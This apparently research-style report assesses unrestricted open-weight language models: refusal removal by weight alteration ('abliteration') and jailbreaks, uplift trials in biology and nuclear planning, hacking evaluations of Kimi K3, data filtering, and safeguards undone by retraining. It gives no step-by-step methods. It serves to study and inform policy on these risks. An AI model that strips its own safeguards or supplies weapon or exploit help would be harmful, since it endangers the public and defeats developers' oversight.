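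The share of requests that get a correct answer is the compliance rate multiplied by the accuracy of the answers. Suppose an unrestricted model answers 80 per cent of requests. If 35 per cent of its answers are right, the user gets a correct answer to 28 per cent of requests. If 79 per cent are right, that share rises to 63 per cent. These figures come from unrelated tests and don't measure accuracy on dangerous subjects, but they show how a small model and a large one with the same compliance rate can differ greatly in how often they give correct answers.

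### What removing refusals costs

Bypassing a model's refusals can make its answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines this loss as the fraction of the model's original accuracy that disappears after the bypass. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) finds that the loss shrinks as models become more capable. Both papers study people who bypass refusals with prompts, and altering the weights may have different effects.

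*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested altered weights directly, by comparing two ordinary models with altered versions of the same models. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for a common way of removing refusals.) The task was one that none of them would refuse, predicting whether a share price would rise or fall in the coming week. Each of the four models made five predictions for each of 60 Polish companies in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. Both models in a pair saw the same evidence.

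The altered models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one pair and 7.4 in the other. None of the models had any real skill at the task, so the alteration made their forecasts more optimistic but no more accurate. The altered models followed instructions about as well as the originals, except that one was less specific about what would change its forecast.

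The altered models also expressed less doubt. Each model had to write a sentence arguing against its own prediction, and the altered versions used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain". In one pair, these fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words, and in the other from 3.5 to 1.3. But one altered model gave slightly lower numerical confidence ratings than its original, while the other gave higher ones.

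This is a draft by an independent researcher. It covers only two families of models and one unusual task, and Fafuła settled on the list of doubt words after running the experiment. Still, if altered models express less doubt on other subjects too, their mistakes will be harder to spot, especially for users who know too little to check the answers.

Some altered models have faults unrelated to their refusals. One copy in the experiment came with an outdated settings file that garbled part of the instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła noticed the problem by comparing the processed text piece by piece, then threw out the results and reran that part of the experiment. Someone who downloads the same copy to use at home is unlikely to check and may get worse answers without knowing why.

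## How much does an unrestricted answer help someone who intends harm?

An unrestricted model's answer helps someone who intends harm only if they couldn't easily have found the same information elsewhere and have the means to act on it. A better explanation makes almost no difference to an individual who wants a nuclear weapon, because the means are so hard to get. For someone who wants a scam message or a sexual abuse image, the model can produce most of what they need. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between, and much of the experimental evidence is about them.

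### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. If someone's chance of success is 15 per cent with a model and 10 per cent without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Marginal risk is how much a newly released model adds to the risk from existing models, search engines and books.

How much an answer helps depends on the baseline, meaning what researchers assume the person already has. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with two baselines. Beam scored 61 per cent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. According to SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the human comparison, a score of 31 per cent beats the median expert biologist. The company also gave the test to 12 other open-weight models, and the best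 of them scored 60.7 per cent. Beam's lead is therefore 30 points over the expert baseline but only 0.3 points over models that anyone could already download.

Reflection AI based its release decision on the second kind of comparison. It rated Beam's risk as "Limited", meaning that the model doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. This is a reasonable way for one developer to decide, because withholding Beam would not have removed the other 12 models.

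Every developer can use this reasoning, so small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. Suppose ten companies each release a model that raises a misuser's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous model. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds very little, yet the chance has risen by ten points. To detect the total increase, someone also has to compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine and a textbook before chatbots existed.

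Measuring the effect of removing a model's refusals requires another baseline, namely what the same person could get from an ordinary chatbot. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, ordinary models often complied when the user claimed to be doing research, so someone who lies convincingly about their purpose gains less from an unrestricted model than someone who states it openly.

### The information is already public

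The usual objection to worries about unrestricted models is that the models only repeat what is already in libraries and on the internet. According to Michigan Public, the developer of a program that removes refusals told NPR that AI is like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. This is a good objection to any test that treats a detailed answer as dangerous without checking whether a search would have found the same information.

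One reply is that a model does more than retrieve facts. It can combine scattered information into one explanation, as Howard Morland did by hand for his article in *The Progressive*. It can also tailor a plan to the user's budget, skills and language, which a textbook can't do. When something goes wrong, the user can describe the problem and ask what to change. Troubleshooting may be the most valuable of these in laboratory work, where most beginners fail repeatedly, but it helps only if the model's diagnosis is right and the user can carry out the advice.

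An unrestricted answer may also help an attacker plan faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, by the campaign group Counter Extremism Project, argues that the effort of planning an attack used to give people time to reconsider and the authorities time to notice. Faster planning would leave less time for both. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how long a particular attacker would have taken without AI.

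Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, worries less about the information than about the encouragement. He told NPR that some altered models respond to violent plans with bubbly enthusiasm, which might push someone with no other social contact further towards violence. The objection that the information is already public doesn't address this concern, because a library book doesn't respond to a reader's plans with enthusiasm. But Hunter was describing how the models behave in demonstrations, which doesn't show how often they have influenced a real attacker.

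Using a local model lowers the chance that anyone will notice the question, though the privacy doesn't improve the answer. A downloaded textbook is just as private, but a local model can also answer follow-up questions privately.

Ordinary chatbots can also combine information, tailor it and troubleshoot problems for anyone whose request they accept. An unrestricted local model mainly adds privacy and help with openly violent plans.

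### Nuclear weapons: knowledge and means

The US government tested the public-information objection on nuclear weapons. In May 1964, a government weapons laboratory in California hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to find out whether capable people unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified information. The project ended in April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The "Nth country" was whichever country might be next to get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

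In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, reached a similar result with far less support. He wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, and Zhang and Henderson quote him as reasoning that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could".

Both projects produced only designs on paper, so neither the physicists nor Phillips had to obtain fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. Making it takes enrichment plants, or reactors and reprocessing plants, along with many skilled workers and years of spending that other governments are likely to notice. Stealing it requires getting past guards. Phillips therefore concluded that if the knowledge is easy to get, governments have to protect the material.

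A simple model makes the point clearer. Let *k* be the chance that someone knows enough to succeed, and *m* the chance that they can get everything else they need. Their overall chance of success is *k* × *m*. A perfect answer raises *k* to 1, so the most it can add is:

(1 − *k*) × *m*

An explanation can raise the chance of success by at most *m*, the chance of getting the material, equipment and people. If *m* is one in a million for a lone individual, even a flawless explanation adds at most one in a million. A government with its own reactors has a much larger *m*, but it can also hire physicists, so *k*, its chance of having the knowledge without the explanation, is already close to 1. The explanation adds little in either case, although it might save a government some time.

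The calculation assumes that the model can't help with *m*, for example by suggesting how to obtain the material. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and a security consultancy, tested something close to this assumption in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts plan imaginary attacks. One group used an unreleased AI model, another used ordinary internet search, and a third planned with search and then revised their plans with the model. In the nuclear scenario, participants planned how a smuggler with $75,000 would acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

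The model gave no meaningful uplift in the nuclear scenario. The experts rated its instruction expert quality in 26 per cent of the plans made with AI, but put the average chance of success at only about 8 per cent. Good instructions evidently didn't make the nuclear material much easier to get.

In testing, Amazon's model provided material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and in new tests the uplift no longer crossed the threshold. These fixes would be less dependable in an open-weight release because users could undo the retraining and would not have to run the filter.

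The study counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones. It could have missed a smaller benefit. Nobody carried out the plans, so experts could only guess at their chances of success.

### Harms that need little besides a computer

Many harms require nothing as hard to get as fissile material. A fraudster needs a way to reach victims and collect their money, but both are much easier to get. When a model generates a sexual abuse image, the image itself is the harm.

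| Harm | Main obstacle apart from information | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Fissile material, industry and skilled people | Very little |
| Biological weapon | Laboratory skills, equipment and materials | Help with planning and design; less clearly with laboratory work |
| Knife attack | Almost none | Little useful information, but possibly encouragement |
| Fraud | Reaching victims and collecting the money | Convincing messages in large numbers |
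| Sexual abuse images | Almost none | The image itself |

A model doesn't always help much with an attack that is already easy to carry out. Anyone can buy a kitchen knife, and an attacker hardly needs instructions for using one. A model helps most when it can write or draw what the attacker is missing.

### What happened when beginners had AI help

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But it was unclear whether a beginner with access to such a model could do the laboratory work.

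*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial was somewhat closer to unrestricted use than one with ordinary chatbots would be.

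Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial was large enough to detect only a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

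The results for individual steps were more favourable to AI. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values included no benefit.

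Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI lost confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models had often suggested the wrong materials, and beginners have trouble recognising that kind of mistake.

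AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology questions and design problems. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts without it. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, ten of whom alternated between working with and without AI. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

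About 90 per cent of these novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so removing the refusals would have given them little extra help. But the participants were answering test questions, and someone who openly described a plan to hurt people would probably have been refused more often.

The two studies are reasonably consistent, since a model can answer a written question correctly but can't do the physical laboratory work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also finds that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials that recruit only beginners could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

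### OpenAI's worst-case test and what has changed since

A trial with ordinary models doesn't show what a determined group could do by altering one. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI altered versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more.

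OpenAI could remove the model's refusals almost completely without making it less capable. But even the specially altered versions performed worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered model was also much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

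On most biology tests, gpt-oss performed about as well as other open-weight models or slightly better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They acknowledged that they had not given the competing models the same treatment as gpt-oss. They therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst, which made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. Correcting the comparison would strengthen OpenAI's case for release.

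These results are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since replaced the open-weight competitors, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, with stronger models. By November 2026, all 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the expert mark on the pathogen test. Falling short of o3 is also no longer reassuring, because o3 is now well behind the frontier.

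The 2025 trials are also becoming outdated. Hong and colleagues' participants mostly used models released by June 2025, asking them for advice and then doing the work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own. This gives a beginner fewer chances to make mistakes on the computer, but the beginner still has to do the laboratory work.

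Hacking has changed even more. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best models were still much less capable than expert attackers. Michigan Public reports that by spring 2026, the most advanced closed models were becoming good at finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them. Open-weight models follow some months behind, and hacking doesn't require a laboratory.

### Known cases

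Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly reported cases of terrorist, extremist and mass violence in which someone used AI for practical help. By July 2026, its tracker listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, according to an announcement republished by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. AI played some part in these cases, but the people who died might have died anyway.

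Several cases from 2025 show how AI's role in an attack can vary. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, mentions a man who used generative AI to plan an explosion in Las Vegas in which he killed himself. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old used it to draft a manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at a school. In New York, a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks said that he had "used AI" to help make it. GNET considers it difficult to determine what difference AI made in any of these three cases. In Israel, prosecutors charged a teenager over an attempted stabbing at a police station in Tira, and the AI Incident Database (2026) records an allegation that he had consulted ChatGPT.

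None of these four cases is known to have involved an unrestricted local model. ChatGPT is the only product named in them, and NPR reports more generally that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards intact to plan mass violence. The tracker's headline figures don't separate mainstream chatbots from unrestricted models, so they don't show that unrestricted models have caused 70 deaths, or any particular number.

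The evidence about unrestricted models and terrorism is much thinner. The Counter Extremism Project reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research blowing up Trump Tower. The boast was anonymous and is not linked to any known attack, and the "uncensored" AI could have been a hosted service as easily as a local model.

Evidence about fraud and hacking is also mostly anecdotal. On one cybercrime forum, a user wanted AI help with scam calls, and another user recommended a program for removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues mention reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. 10a Labs found 411 malicious applications, which shows that some people build criminal tools on unrestricted models, but not how many victims those tools have.

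Sexual abuse imagery is the clear exception. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, though people also misuse mainstream services for this. The finding concerns image models, which are different software from language models without refusals. Still, it shows that offenders will adopt open-weight models in large numbers when these models produce what they want and hosted services try to block it.

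### Why local use is undercounted

Investigators learn about much AI misuse from the records of hosted services, which don't exist for a local model. Even when police search a suspect's computer and find saved conversations, a public statement or news report may say only that the suspect used "AI".

Unequal detection rates can badly distort the totals. If investigators discovered one in five misuses of hosted chatbots but only one in fifty misuses of local models, hosted misuse would appear ten times as often among known cases even if the two were equally common.

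Known cases probably undercount local misuse less for violent attacks than for fraud. Police normally search an attacker's devices afterwards and may find saved conversations, whereas many fraudsters are never caught. Court cases also lag behind events by months or years, and unrestricted models became much easier to make only in late 2025. The small number of known cases therefore doesn't prove that local misuse is rare, but it isn't evidence of many hidden cases either.

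Users of some hosted services leave almost as little evidence as someone running a model locally. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) describes online services that run unrestricted models for their customers, advertise that they keep no logs and accept payment in cryptocurrency.

### Would terrorists use them?

Some terrorism researchers think the danger from AI in general is overstated. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) judge generative AI by what it lets terrorists do, how easily they can get it and what effect it has. They accept that it is widely available and speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but they find little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt, and an AI model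 that invents facts is not very reliable.

They also point out that unconventional weapons are hard to make and use. Al-Qaida spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, yet has never shown a serious ability to use such weapons in an attack. Better information might have helped, but the group also needed people who could make the weapons work.

Other sceptics expect the effect to build up slowly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, in a study of Islamic State's use of AI, find that AI only moderately worsens the more likely scenarios, such as propaganda and attack planning. But they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time.

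Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with most of Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin's reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, an unrestricted model on private hardware should suit them very well. It also removes one drawback the three researchers identify, that using AI can alert the authorities or leave evidence behind.

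Hadley is right that terrorists' preference for simple tools is little reassurance now that unrestricted models are simple to use. But his reply is about whether terrorists will adopt the models, and the sceptics also doubt how much the models would help. A group could use one every day and still save only a modest amount of time. The tracker doesn't show how much the models help, because it records that AI was involved and not what would have happened without it.

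Hadley's view on nuclear weapons is close to the sceptics'. He thinks the focus should be more on how people already use AI for fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation than on whether it could give someone instructions for a nuclear bomb.

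## What still limits a local model once its refusals are gone?

An unrestricted local model will attempt almost any request, but its answers are still limited by what it learned in training and how capable it is. The most capable open-weight models also need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Developers can limit a model's knowledge by filtering its training data, and some are looking for safeguards that are harder to remove than refusals.

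### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data before pre-training. If the filter works, someone who later removes the model's refusals still won't get useful information on that subject, because the model never learned it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers used all the data for one model and filtered versions of it for others.

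They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words from a long list, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 per cent of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the rest and decided which to remove.

Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. For most of the training text, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search caught, about 8 per cent of the documents. They would rather lose harmless biology than let something dangerous through.

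The researchers measured the result with fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model can easily score well on such tests without having that knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

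The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But none of the models was very good, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the original biology questions. Filtering a frontier model's training data might reduce its abilities more, and removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

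### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, in 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtering withstood this more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pre-training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

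The ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good text to train on may be the bigger obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. A truly dangerous one would probably need more help from experts, and someone who had that help might not need the model.

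Giving a filtered model the information in the prompt is much easier. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A user who has the right paper can therefore still get help with it, and a model connected to a search engine may find the paper on its own. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped the models from using the supplied information. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the information.

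How much this weakness matters depends on what the user could do alone. If a search engine can find the paper, the user can find it without the model, which then only helps them understand it. Human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect even false documents about biology made the models better at guessing.

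### What filtering can't remove

Casper and colleagues' 2026 review of open technical problems with open-weight models finds that filtering is most durable when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can catch the few documents that a precise fact comes from, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a bad idea.

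How the filtering is done also matters. According to the review, OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for the gpt-oss models. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another failed. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters.

Nuclear physics would probably be harder to filter than the biology in *Deep Ignorance*, because the same principles apply to reactors and weapons. A word search would catch reactor manuals, medical textbooks and histories of the Cold War. Removing all of these would make the model useless to a nuclear engineering student, but keeping them would leave in most of the science that John Aristotle Phillips and the government's three young physicists started from, since they worked only from unclassified material.

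A filter checks documents one at a time, so it can't remove a conclusion that no single document contains. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data. If they can, a filter will become less effective as models get better at reasoning, even if it catches every document it was designed to catch.

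Without classified knowledge, developers also can't tell which public facts to filter from training data. A government could help them, as the US government did with Anthropic's classifier, but the documents such a filter removed would show anyone seeking dangerous information what to read. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, even though the material was fairly harmless.

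A leaky nuclear filter may still do less damage than a leaky biological one, because fissile material is so hard to get.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Other researchers try to protect a model after pre-training, so that its safeguards survive when someone alters the weights. They may train the model so that its refusals are harder to remove, or try to erase dangerous knowledge in a way that later training can't easily reverse. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and retraining, so the practical aim is to make doing so too much trouble.

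Safeguards meant to survive further training have so far usually been easy to remove. Their inventors often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack similar safeguards, even the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Inventors tend to test against a narrow set of attacks, and a safeguard that resists one kind of change may fail against another. Safeguards that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

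Few developers publish tests of what happens when someone deliberately alters their model. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful purposes.

A developer can also publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that users need its cooperation for every answer. This makes the model slower, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the weights is even less practical, because current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. With either method, users can't run the complete model on their own, so the review treats both as steps toward a full release.

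### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier.

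When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. It has grown by 29 days since then because no one has published a better open-weight model, and it will keep growing until someone does. Closed developers may have reached the same score privately before releasing anything, so the gap with their best internal models could be longer.

The gap is often wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a comparison that the research group Epoch AI made in October 2026, before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The table also includes Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the general gap.

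| Source | Ability measured | Date | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General, US models only | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General, average | January to May 2026 | Several | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

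Estimates of how far behind open-weight models are can differ by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train for the public tests, which would make open-weight models look better on them than they are.

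### The Kimi K3 evaluation

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI had put the model online but had not yet published its weights. Kimi K3 performed well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

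One test asked models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

Another test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

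The simulation was easier than a real attack because the testers gave the model a foothold in the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access.

For an ordinary attacker, the gap is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see the most the models could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker wouldn't have to remove its refusals first. Another model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

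### Why a lag only delays a risk

If closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models are six months behind, anyone can download a model with that ability in July. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards.

Open-weight models can catch up with closed ones within months. In spring 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by the end of the year an open-weight model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the earlier ones. Moonshot AI published the weights in November, about five months after the closed model came out. The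 gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, but the models anyone could download had become considerably more dangerous.

An attacker also needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, not the best one. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the code can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the model that Barry places six to seven months behind, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Better closed models would not have protected users still waiting for the update.

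A lag therefore helps most where defenders can act within a few months. A software company may be able to fix a flaw and release an update in that time, but hospitals and small businesses often run old systems for years. Once the lag has passed, the open-weight model remains available even if closed models pull further ahead.

### What fits on a home computer

Most people can't run the leading open-weight models at home. Raschka lists Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, at about a trillion weights. Even if a user rounds each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, the file takes up:

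1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

That is more than 30 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Holding it would take at least seven 80-gigabyte graphics chips, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its weights for each token, which makes it faster, but the computer still needs quick access to all of them. The 8-billion-weight models that fit on a laptop are much more likely to be wrong, as the small models' results on nuclear engineering questions showed.

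A hosted service removes this limit, because the provider supplies the chips and the user pays for each answer. The prices are low. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and roughly $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

But the user then depends on a provider again, which may use filters and keep records. A more skilled user can rent only the chips and run an altered model on them. The owner of the chips may then never see the conversations, but usually has some record of who paid.

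Someone who wants both privacy and a capable model can also wait. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics chip matched the best models of any kind from a year or less before. According to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, the chip cost under $2,500, and the real delay may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

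## Should the law restrict the publication of model weights?

Neither the European Union nor the United States currently bans developers from publishing model weights, although some laws require tests or reports for the largest models. Several American proposals would add more requirements, and some would let the government stop a model it considers dangerous. There is a good case for making developers test their most capable models before publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A broader restriction is harder to justify while foreign developers publish models that are at least as capable.

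### Why regulators look at release

Laws against misuse apply to what a person does with a model, but authorities may never find out about misuse when the model runs locally. Publication is much easier to see because a known company does it openly. It is also the last point at which one decision covers every copy. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

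If a regulator wrongly delays a release, the developer can still publish a few months later, but a release that was wrongly allowed can't be undone. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that does harm at a steady rate, and somebody notices after a month. A company that hosts the model can switch it off then. Downloaded copies might go on doing harm for two years, 24 times as long, until defenders have fixed everything the model can attack.

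Delaying a model's release also has drawbacks. Researchers and defenders have to wait for it, and customers who can't wait may choose a foreign model and stay with it.

### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company reportedly prompted the order by telling officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

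The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports, and planned to restore access the next day.

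The legal basis was shaky. The department required a licence for every foreigner everywhere, but it relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence that is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Mayer Brown notes that it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

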